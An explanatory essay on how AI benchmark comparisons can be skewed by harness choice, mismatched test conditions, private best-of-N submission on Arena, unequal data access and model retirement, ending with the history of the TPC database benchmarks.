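When each task is attempted several times, Opus 5 leads on average, Opus 4.8 leads if one success is enough, and Fable 5.1 ties for first if every attempt must succeed. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With three attempts, a model that solves every task half the time would therefore get 87.5%, while a model that always solves the same half of the tasks would stay at 50%. Repeating a task is different from best-of-N submission, where a developer tests several versions of a system and publishes only the best.

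Evaluators must also decide how to score runs in which the software crashes. Toolathlon's public leaderboard counts a run as a failure if the harness produced nothing, which happened in 11 of Opus 4.8's 324 runs. Opus 4.8 scores 76.2% there, compared with 79.9% in Anthropic's harness, and Anthropic attributes the difference to these empty runs.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical command-line tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, an evaluator could count a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 try instead. Counting refusals as failures captures a problem users will notice, but it understates what the model can do. Using Opus 4.8 is closer to how people experience the product, but the score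 then partly reflects the older model's performance.

### How much the harness affects a ranking

Changing the harness alters the ranking of models only if some gain more from the change than others, so researchers have tested several models in several harnesses.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small test on τ-bench, where a model handles requests from a simulated customer. Three models each tried the same 15 shop tasks in four harnesses. In one, where the model called tools directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o solved 10 each. In ReAct, where the model writes out its reasoning between actions, Sonnet solved eight, Haiku seven and GPT-4o six, so GPT-4o fell behind Haiku. But when the researchers repeated one of Sonnet's runs under identical conditions, its total rose from 11 to 13. A one-task gap between two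 models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, although all three models did worst in ReAct.

A larger experiment shows more clearly that a harness can favour one developer's models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses, or scaffolds, on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and gave each model three attempts per question. On the harder questions, a harness that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct for the Claude models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, so a leaderboard that used it would have favoured Anthropic. Before running the tests, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but on the harder questions Anthropic's strongest model gained the most from the more structured harnesses.

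*Mingbird* (2026) gives 28 points as the largest effect on a single model in Starace's experiment. It also cites another study, with 66 combinations of settings, in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses.

The best evidence that the choice of harness can matter little is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three downloadable models on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. One harness, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing, and have no such limit. For two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, accuracy hardly changed. Only one of six comparisons between harnesses was statistically significant, with a difference of 1.7 points.

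Across all the runs, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%. Most of the rest came from the tasks or from chance. Harnesses explained a ninth as much variance as models, but variance is measured in squared units, so they typically moved scores about a third as much. The effect of the harness is small, but it could still decide a close ranking.

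These results are compatible if the effect depends on the benchmark, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that it does. On some benchmarks, changing only the harness substantially changed which models looked best. The paper also found that two harnesses may solve different tasks even when neither is better overall. An unchanged overall score can therefore mislead a company that needs one particular kind of task done.

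### The launches of September 2026

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI launched models, and each published a score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the four scores.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
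| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

The scores for Muse, Astra and Fable match their developers' own publications. OpenAI's table has Gemini at 73.8%, a trivial difference.

Meta tested Muse itself and took its rivals' scores from DeepSWE's public leaderboard, Marie reports, so these scores do not come from one experiment. The leaderboard tests every model under common conditions, running each in mini-swe-agent through the full set of tasks four times and listing each effort level separately, according to Epoch AI. Two days after the launch, Muse was still missing from the leaderboard, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026).

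Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* gives Opus 5 a score of 74.0%, which is 1.4 points behind Muse, or less than two tasks out of 113. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) includes a copy of the leaderboard from June, with margins of error of four points either way for Fable 5 and six for GPT-5.5. With margins like these, nobody can tell which of the top three September models is best.

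Fable 5.1's lower score is harder to dismiss, especially because Anthropic measured it. In OpenAI's table, two older Anthropic models score higher, Fable 5 at 69.9% and Opus 5 at 73.7%. Anthropic thinks DeepSWE's hidden tests rejected some solutions for being more thorough than the reference solution, for example by checking their inputs. Anthropic does not name the harness it used, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the model.

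On other benchmarks, the companies disagreed about the same models:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. These scores include partial credit. Anthropic used a revised set of tasks from August 2026 and made further fixes to task files and grading scripts, which it had reported to the benchmark's makers. It reran its older models under the same conditions and warned that the results were not comparable with earlier ones. According to Marie, Google then copied the 75.4% score into its own table.

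OpenAI avoided Anthropic's modified version by using a score of 70.2% for Opus 5 from the benchmark's makers, who ran the model with the official settings on the tasks that work without the internet. Astra scored 72.6% on those tasks, so OpenAI could fairly say that Astra was ahead. Comparing Astra's 72.6% with Anthropic's 75.4% would have put Opus 5 ahead instead. On its page, Meta does not explain its figure of 68.3%, which may come from an older release of the tasks. In a review of the original OSWorld, Epoch AI had already listed changes to the benchmark's data as one reason its scores were hard to compare.

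AutomationBench, from Zapier, tests whether an agent can complete business tasks across many apps. Anthropic quotes the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. Meta reports much higher scores for every model, so it must have run a different test, perhaps with other tasks or more lenient scoring, but it does not explain the difference on its page. Muse's 49.6% in Meta's table therefore can't be compared with the 41.4% that OpenAI reports for Astra, because Opus 5 scored 50.3% in Meta's table and only 26.9% in OpenAI's. Meta's figures show only that Muse and Opus 5 did about equally well on the test Meta ran.

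Even one extra instruction can make a comparison unequal. On FrontierCode, OpenAI told Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. Anthropic had found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope changes, but reported its scores without one. Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. OpenAI says that the instruction resembles what Astra receives in Codex, its coding tool, and that it did not optimise the wording for the test. The score therefore fairly describes Astra's performance in Codex, but Astra's 0.9-point lead over Fable 5.1 is not evidence that it is a better model.

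### Tuning one side and copying the other

A developer has good reason to find the best harness, prompt and effort level for its own model, but little reason to do so for a rival's. This asymmetry is Marie's main criticism. The developer runs new tests of its own model in a setup it knows well, but may compare the results with competitors' older scores, or with scores obtained at lower effort settings or in a different harness.

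Take two invented models, each tested in a common harness and in its developer's own:

| | Common harness | Own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 64 |
| Model B | 58 | 68 |

If A's developer tests A in its own harness and copies B's score from a public leaderboard that uses the common harness, A leads 64 to 58. If B's developer does the same for B, B leads 68 to 62. Each developer can therefore publish a table of genuine scores that ranks its own system first.

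Comparison tables can mix sources within a single row. Marie traces several of OpenAI's figures to Anthropic's announcement, and OpenAI's Humanity's Last Exam scores for three Claude models do match Anthropic's. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI uses Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5.1 but the public leaderboard's figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5, which differ from Anthropic's by 3.3 points and one point respectively. Neither difference changes the order of the models, but readers would not guess that the row combines two experiments.

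Copying a rival's published score is often fairer than rerunning its model, though. The developer knows how to get the best from the model, while an outsider may use the wrong interface, set a token limit too low or count a provider's errors as the model's failures. Marie accepts that quoting a published score can be better than running a competitor in an unfamiliar setup, if the source is clear and the conditions match.

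Two companies have written this preference into their methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* describes using rivals' self-reported scores by default and running the rivals only where no published score existed. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, for an earlier Muse model, goes further by using the higher score where Meta had both a rival's self-reported score and a result from its own run of that model. This gives the rival the benefit of any luck and protects it from a poor rerun, but readers may still be comparing scores that mean different things.

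HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to doctors' questions, shows how a comparison can depend on whether a company copies another company's published scores or reruns its models. Anthropic reported 62.1% for Fable 5.1 and 63.3% for Fable 5, after adjusting for answer length. OpenAI reran both models and got 58.1% and 60.9%, while Astra got 63.4%. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's figures, Astra's lead over Fable 5 would have been 0.1 percentage points instead of 2.5.

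But copying Anthropic's scores would have mixed two graders, because Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to mark the answers and OpenAI used GPT-5.4. OpenAI's rerun used the same grader for every model in its comparison with Claude, which is better practice, although the grader was OpenAI's own. A sceptic might want a third company's model to mark both sets of answers.

Unequal test conditions do not always put the publisher's own model ahead. OpenAI's table shows Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, by 65.0% to 57.2%, and Meta's shows Opus 5 ahead of Muse on OSWorld 2.0. Unequal conditions are most likely to mislead when the top scores are close, because a few points from a better setup can then change which model ranks first.

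### One harness for all, or each system's best

One remedy is to run every model in the same harness. DeepSWE's leaderboard and SWE-bench's minimal-harness leaderboard, "Bash Only", both do this. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a full run of current models on Bash Only because the results did not come from the AI labs. A common harness removes one source of unequal treatment and lets others repeat the test. It also helps small developers, who may have a good model but no money to build an elaborate tool around it.

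However, the same harness does not suit every model equally. According to an announcement that Willison quotes, Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its coding tool, Muse Code, using examples of work done in that tool. A test in mini-swe-agent would remove a tool that Meta designed the model to use. Claude Opus 4.5's gain of 9.5 points in Claude Code suggests that Anthropic's models have had a similar disadvantage in some standard harnesses. A standard harness favours models that work well with a plain command line or that were trained on the harness the leaderboard uses. Once a popular leaderboard has settled on a public harness, developers can easily train their models on it deliberately.

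Using the same harness for every model can distort comparisons of token use, even when the harness barely affects accuracy. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses. GLM therefore used nearly three times as many tokens as Kimi in Pi, but less than one and a half times as many in mini-swe-agent.

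The other remedy is to test each model in its best available harness. Terminal-Bench 4.0's leaderboard has results for Claude models in Claude Code and for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This approach is closer to what many customers buy, and it does not penalise developers for designing a model and a tool together. In the invented example, it ranks B first, while a common harness ranks A first.

Testing each model with its best harness favours companies with the staff and computing budget to keep improving one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent research, estimates that developers' own harnesses give Claude and Gemini models an advantage of 2–4 points over the best open-source results. The survey attributes this to prompts, how answers are selected and extra computing. Some of the advantage may come from real engineering that customers also get, and some from adjusting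 the harness until the benchmark score rises, a risk that Epoch AI sees in any harness customised for one model. The choice of "best" harness is also never final, because a rival can always argue that a better one would have changed the result.

The right remedy depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model for an existing product needs results from that product's harness. CursorBench, for example, tests every model in the harness of Cursor, a coding tool, so its ranking is useful to Cursor's customers even if some models would do better in other harnesses. Someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex needs a test of those complete products. For judging a model by itself, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing it in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change between them. If model A beat model B in most of them, that would be much better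 evidence than a win in any single one.

Testing in several harnesses is expensive, since ten models in three harnesses need thirty sets of runs, but some evaluators have started doing it. In February 2026 Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex to its own set-up for SWE-bench Verified. Developers still publish DeepSWE scores from different harnesses under the same name. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists an October 2026 score that Google DeepMind obtained for Gemini 4 Argon in mini-swe-agent, and a score from the Chinese developer Moonshot's launch table that was obtained in Claude Code.

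## Submission rules and selective publication

A leaderboard's submission rules can favour some developers even when all of them face the same tasks, scoring and test conditions. The organisers decide who may enter, how many versions of a system each developer may test, and which results to publish. A developer that can test many versions in private and release the one with the highest score has an advantage over a rival with a single attempt. This advantage is the subject of a long dispute over Arena, a public ranking of AI models that launched in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena.

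### Blind votes and the Bradley-Terry model

Unlike most benchmarks, Arena has no fixed set of tasks. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site then reveals the names. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By May 2025 the site had collected over three million votes and evaluated more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025).

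Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would come out ahead. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method that also rates players in sports and online games. Each AI model has a score R, and the chance that a voter prefers A to B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

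If A has 1300 points and B has 1200, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of their battles. With a ten-point lead, A should win 51.4%, an advantage hardly any user would notice. Arena's software searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable and calculates a margin of error for each.

The method can also compare models that have never faced each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the two 100-point gaps add up to 200 points, so A should beat C in 76% of battles. This assumes that the battles took place under similar conditions and that a chain of opponents connects every pair of models.

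Arena can add terms to the formula to correct for other influences on voters. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to correct for each bias.

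### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score was above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then discovered that the leaderboard model, which Meta had optimised for conversation, was not the one it had released.

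LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the released version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to suit human preference. It also said that it was updating its policies. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the released version came 32nd, and warns against reading too much into small gaps between scores.

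Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

An experimental version of the model earned the score of 1417, as Meta had mentioned, so the score was very weak evidence about the model people could download. Collecting more votes would not have solved this problem, because voters really did like the experimental version. The only solution is a rule that the tested model and the released model must be the same.

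### Private testing

A few weeks after the Maverick episode, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Eight of the paper's 13 authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and another works at the Allen Institute for AI, which also enters models. The paper acknowledges Cohere's involvement and says the study began when the researchers noticed that Arena seemed to show Cohere's Aya Expanse to voters less often than rival models. Cohere would benefit from the proposed reforms, which is a reason to check the paper's evidence carefully.

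The researchers combined data on about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's published data leave out private models, so they also ran a program that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted each anonymous model to identify itself. Besides Meta's 27 variants, they found ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from a university. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Cohere had submitted four to the main leaderboard for the study's own experiments.

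A model can misidentify itself. Some of Arena's own experimental models, which pass each prompt to another company's model, answered that they were ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 variants credited to Meta, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, gave only 18 identifying answers between them. The count of 27 could therefore be slightly off, but Arena did not dispute it in its reply to the paper.

The practice may have begun before the study. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues think Google is unlikely to have regained the lead so quickly without testing several variants at once. The timing is weaker evidence than the code names, because a company may simply release models often.

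Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. Since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including those that read images, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also rejected the charge of an "unstated policy", because its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

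Arena is right that private testing was not a secret, but in the same reply it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. A small lab reading the earlier rules could easily have missed this option, which may be why no university took part. Willison notes that visitors enjoy trying models before release, but says the scale of the testing surprised him.

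### The mathematics of best-of-N submission

Suppose a developer makes a best-of-N submission, and the N variants' measured scores are drawn independently from the same normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest score falls below a given level only if all N scores do. If each score has probability p of falling below that level, all N do with probability p^N.

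For ten variants, p^N equals one half when p is 0.933. In a normal distribution, 93.3% of draws fall below the point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten scores is above this point half the time. For 27 variants, the halfway point is 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the highest score is slightly above these midpoints:

expected highest score = μ + c × σ

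Here c is 1.54 for ten variants, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so each extra variant adds less than the one before. Singh and colleagues use √(2 ln N) in place of c, where N is the number of variants, but this is accurate only when N is extremely large. For 27 variants it gives 2.57 instead of 2.00, which overstates the gain by more than a quarter.

The measured scores vary for two reasons, luck and real differences between the variants:

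σ² = σ_luck² + σ_true²

Luck comes from the limited number of votes. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, σ_luck is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The other part, σ_true, is the spread that would remain if every variant received unlimited votes. When a developer picks the variant with the highest score, a fraction σ_true²/σ² of its expected lead over the average variant is real, and the rest is luck.

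The table gives the expected gain with 3,000 votes per variant. The last two columns assume that σ_true is 20 points, a figure that Singh and colleagues use as an example.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if they differ | Part of that gain that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

If the variants are identical, all of the gain comes from luck, and new votes will eventually remove it. If they differ, most of the gain remains as more people vote, because the developer has found a variant that Arena's voters really prefer.

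Private testing can therefore put a weaker family of models ahead of a stronger one. Suppose company A's variants have an average true score of 1200 and company B's average 1220, both with a spread of 20 points. If A tests 27 variants and releases the best, while B submits one at random, A's score should settle at about 1238 and B's at about 1220.

In practice B would choose using its own tests rather than at random. If B also had 27 variants, and its tests had a correlation of 0.5 with true Arena scores, it would gain about 20 points on average from its choice, compared with A's 38. The advantage of private testing depends on how much more a developer can learn on Arena than elsewhere, so it matters most to companies that lack good tests of what people like.

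Fresh votes correct a lucky score more slowly if the old votes still count. Suppose the winner of 27 identical variants starts with 3,000 votes and a score that is 13 points too high by luck. After 2,000 fresh votes, its score is based on 5,000 votes and is still about eight points too high. If the organisers discarded the earlier votes, the expected error from luck would immediately be zero.

### The dispute over the size of the gain

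In the latest version of their paper, Singh and colleagues simulate a developer that privately tests 20 variants and find that its best score is about 50 points higher than without private testing. The gain was about 100 points in an earlier version, and a summary box in the latest version still gives that earlier figure, but for ten variants.

Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the original simulation drew scores from bell curves and recorded the highest, so the result depended entirely on the variance the researchers chose, not on anything they measured on Arena. Arena ran its own simulation of 50 identical variants, starting from real Arena data. With 3,000 votes, the highest score was only about 11 points too high, and fresh votes would reduce this error to zero.

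Arena is right about the size of the gain from luck. The formula above gives 14 points for the same case, close to Arena's 11, and even Singh and colleagues' looser approximation gives only about 18. Arena is also right that the larger figure depends on an assumed spread, because doubling σ doubles the gain. But Arena's simulation also assumes that the variants are identical, and developers normally test variants because they differ.

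Cohere's experiments on the real site give some idea of both effects. The company submitted two copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly ±20 points.

Arena replied that these margins overlap, so the scores are not evidence of a real difference. It also objected that the researchers had left the margins out, though the latest version of the paper includes them. Two identical models should show no real difference, and chance can easily produce a 17-point gap with margins this wide. Singh and colleagues are also right that a developer free to publish only the score of 1069 would have gained several places by chance. Arena proposes collecting more votes, which would work for identical copies.

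Cohere also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in its internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap slightly here too, but the difference could still be real. If these are 95% margins, as is usual, the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

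A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points among their measured scores. The scores 1059 and 1097 also have a standard deviation of 27. That makes the simulated gain plausible, but one pair of models is very weak evidence, and part of the gap between them is probably luck. Other companies' variants might be much more alike. Arena has the scores of all the private variants, so it could settle the question by publishing their spread without naming the models.

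### When a lasting gain is a real improvement

*Feedback on Figure 7* argues that the simulation fails to distinguish luck from the choice of a better model. It says that luck disappears with more votes and that helping developers choose the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Arena adds that any non-trivial gain must come from substantial improvements to the model.

This is a good argument if the score is meant to measure only what Arena's voters prefer. But Arena says its mission is to evaluate models "across diverse domains, grounded in real-world uses", and its visitors do not represent everyone who uses AI. Singh and colleagues point out that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters and that many of its visitors are software developers. One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

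A variant can therefore win more votes because it is better in general or because it suits this audience. Suppose each accounts for half of the variance between the variants' true scores. Of the lasting 38-point gain from testing 27 variants, 19 points would then reflect general quality, and the other 19 would matter little to anyone whose needs differ from those of Arena's visitors. Fresh votes cannot separate the two, because they come from the same kind of people. A developer would also have to compare the variants on other tests, and nobody has published such a comparison for Meta's 27.

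Arena also defended its rule of publishing scores only for models that the public can use. The rule keeps unavailable products out of the ranking, and the winning variant's score belongs to the model that the company releases. But the public never learns how many variants lost. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many each developer can test, for instance to three at a time.

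Arena instead proposed that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be labelled "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The label helps readers allow for luck, but it does not address the lasting part of the gain. The threshold was also generous, since a developer could test ten variants without a label and still expect about three quarters of the gain from testing 27.

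### Unequal access to votes and prompts

A developer whose model takes part in battles also learns what people ask on Arena. Companies that run their own models see every prompt the site sends them. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could often request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Developers get more prompts if they enter more variants or if their models appear in battles more often.

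The researchers estimated how much of Arena's data had gone to each type of developer. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download. Fully open-source models also have licences with few restrictions on their use.

| Type of model | Number of models | Share of data | Average share per model | Share of models removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% | 80% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% | 87.8% |
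| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% | 89% |

OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected that the paper's figure for open models, then 8.8%, left out open-weight models such as Llama, and that Arena's statistics gave all open models 40.9%. The two open categories in the table add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree on the open models' share. Much of the imbalance comes from the number of models each company enters, but the average proprietary model still received well over twice as much data as the average open-source one.

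The site also showed some models far more often than others. On 31 January 2025, an unreleased Google model with the code name enigma appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the researchers collected, or 34%. GPT-4.5 reached 34% on 28 February. The highest rate for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat, because each company's figure is the highest daily rate for any of its models. Google had 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high rate, but luck alone could not explain a gap this large.

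The rules partly explain this. Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena gave a new model a sampling weight of five until it had 3,000 votes, and one after that. Models in the overall top ten had a weight of three. New models need votes quickly, and Arena says that showing the best models more often makes the site better for visitors. These reasons are sensible, but the policy still gives the most data to companies already ahead.

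Singh and colleagues tested how much training on Arena conversations could help a model. They trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of these conversations in their training data. Another AI model, GPT-4o, then compared the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
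|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. If these win rates had come from human voters, the increase would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, far more than best-of-N submission is likely to add.

Arena rightly objects that the experiment does not establish a 112% improvement on Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. ArenaHard's rankings have had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from existing models and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena conversations. The copies may also have learned a style that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do.

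The data probably do help to some extent. Singh and colleagues found that, in about 197,000 conversations Arena had sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A developer with last month's prompts therefore has a small part of this month's test and a good idea of the rest. The MMLU results suggest that any gain may not extend to other kinds of test, though one multiple-choice benchmark cannot measure everything a chatbot might get better at.

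### Removing models from the ranking's evidence

Arena regularly retires old models from battles. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as having silently left because they averaged ten battles or fewer between early March and late April 2025. Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Open models were more likely to disappear than proprietary ones, but by less than ten percentage points.

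Retiring models can change the scores of those that remain, because the Bradley-Terry model keeps using the old battles while visitors' questions change over time. For example, Russian prompts rose from 1% of all prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The researchers simulated four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first type but only 20% on the second. Early battles were mostly of the first type, and later ones were mostly of the second.

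When all four models were compared to the end, B's later defeats by D counted against it. When D was retired halfway through, B ranked too high because it kept its early wins and avoided those defeats, while D ranked too low because it missed the tasks that suited it.

In another simulation, the researchers restricted which models could be matched against each other, leaving few links between groups of models. The formula then had little evidence for comparing models in different groups, and it put four of the seven models in the wrong order. Because the researchers chose the conditions in both simulations, the results show that removals can distort a ranking, but not that Arena's ranking was badly distorted. Arena corrects for showing some models more often than others, but no correction can supply votes on new questions for a model that has been removed.

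### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena's policy in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, directly addresses the Maverick problem. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, except for those about to be released. To use the exception, a developer must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that it will be identical to the one on Arena. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The version dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, already contained these conditions.

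Arena still lets developers test multiple variants in private, "subject to our system's constraints", and publishes no numerical limit. It gives the results only to the developer and then removes the variants from the site, so readers of the leaderboard cannot tell whether a score is the best of two or the best of 50. Arena has therefore not adopted the paper's main recommendations or the stricter controls that other competitions use, such as limits on submissions or the Ladder method, which reports a new score only if it is clearly better than the previous best.

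In September 2025, Arena extended its "preliminary" label to the score of any model that was on the site anonymously before its release, even if the developer tested only one variant. However, Arena now removes the label after "enough" fresh votes, instead of the fixed 2,000 it required before.

Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes to list a model, although it says it typically collects more. In 2025 it usually required 3,000, or fewer if the model's position was already clear. With only 1,000 votes, σ_luck is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score 22 points too high on average. A company that released its model at that stage would have a considerably larger temporary advantage than in Arena's simulation.

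How quickly the advantage disappears depends on whether Arena still counts votes from before the release. In July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, so it can discard earlier votes. The policy does not commit Arena to doing this for every model that developers have tested in private.

Arena has done more about removals. It keeps a public list of retired models, as the researchers had asked. It normally gives all publicly available models the same chance of appearing in a battle, but adjusts this for accuracy and visitors' experience. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can still include an unreleased one.

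Private testing also remains a source of data. Arena, which sells evaluations to AI developers, gives companies conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. A company that tests more variants can therefore collect more of visitors' prompts.

Outsiders may now find it harder to check the ranking. In May 2025 LMArena promised to publish, from July, all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it. In its policy of late 2026, LMArena mentioned only releasing "a fraction of the data", which may or may not include all of those votes.

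## Who writes, pays for and retires benchmarks

A developer that sees a benchmark's questions early can prepare for them, one that has a say in the design can argue for tasks that suit its products, and an influential one can persuade others to abandon a test it is losing. Yet many benchmarks depend on the companies they rank, because those companies have the money, the experts and the systems.

### Database vendors write the rules

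From the mid-1980s, database vendors advertised their products' speed on TP1, a test of simple bank transactions that had begun inside IBM. TP1 left out the network and the people at the terminals, which made systems look faster than they were, and nobody supervised the tests.

Jim Gray, a database researcher at Tandem, tried to replace an earlier benchmark with a stricter one called DebitCredit. According to DeWitt and Levine's *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, he published it anonymously in a trade magazine on 1 April 1985 and credited 24 contributors, 14 of whom worked for vendors. The test simulated a bank with 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts that needed 100 transactions per second. A vendor that claimed ten times that speed had to use a database ten times as large. Without this rule, a vendor could have used a database small enough to fit in the computer's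 memory, which is much faster to read than a disk.

Gray also published results for five real systems, which he got from the vendors by promising not to name their products. He left out the vendors' names too and used nicknames such as "Lean and Mean", which managed 400 transactions per second, and "Funny", which managed one.

Gray couldn't enforce his rules. Until 1988, vendors published results from their own versions of TP1 and DebitCredit, and Shanley recalls that these claims damaged the credibility of every vendor, including the honest ones. Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, persuaded eight companies to form the TPC on 10 August 1988.

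The council's members, who sold the products it tested, now wrote the rules together. Their first benchmark, TPC-A, was in some ways easier than DebitCredit. It required 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds, whereas DebitCredit had required 95% within one. It also needed fewer simulated terminals, which count towards a system's price. But the members tightened the rules on keeping data correct and required vendors to publish full details of every test. When a rival challenged a result, the whole council voted on whether it broke the rules.

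Members' products shaped their views of the second benchmark, TPC-B. It revived the TP1 approach, and its supporters included makers of servers and database software, who did not sell terminals or networks. Opponents warned that buyers would confuse it with the first benchmark, since both reported transactions per second, but the supporters won.

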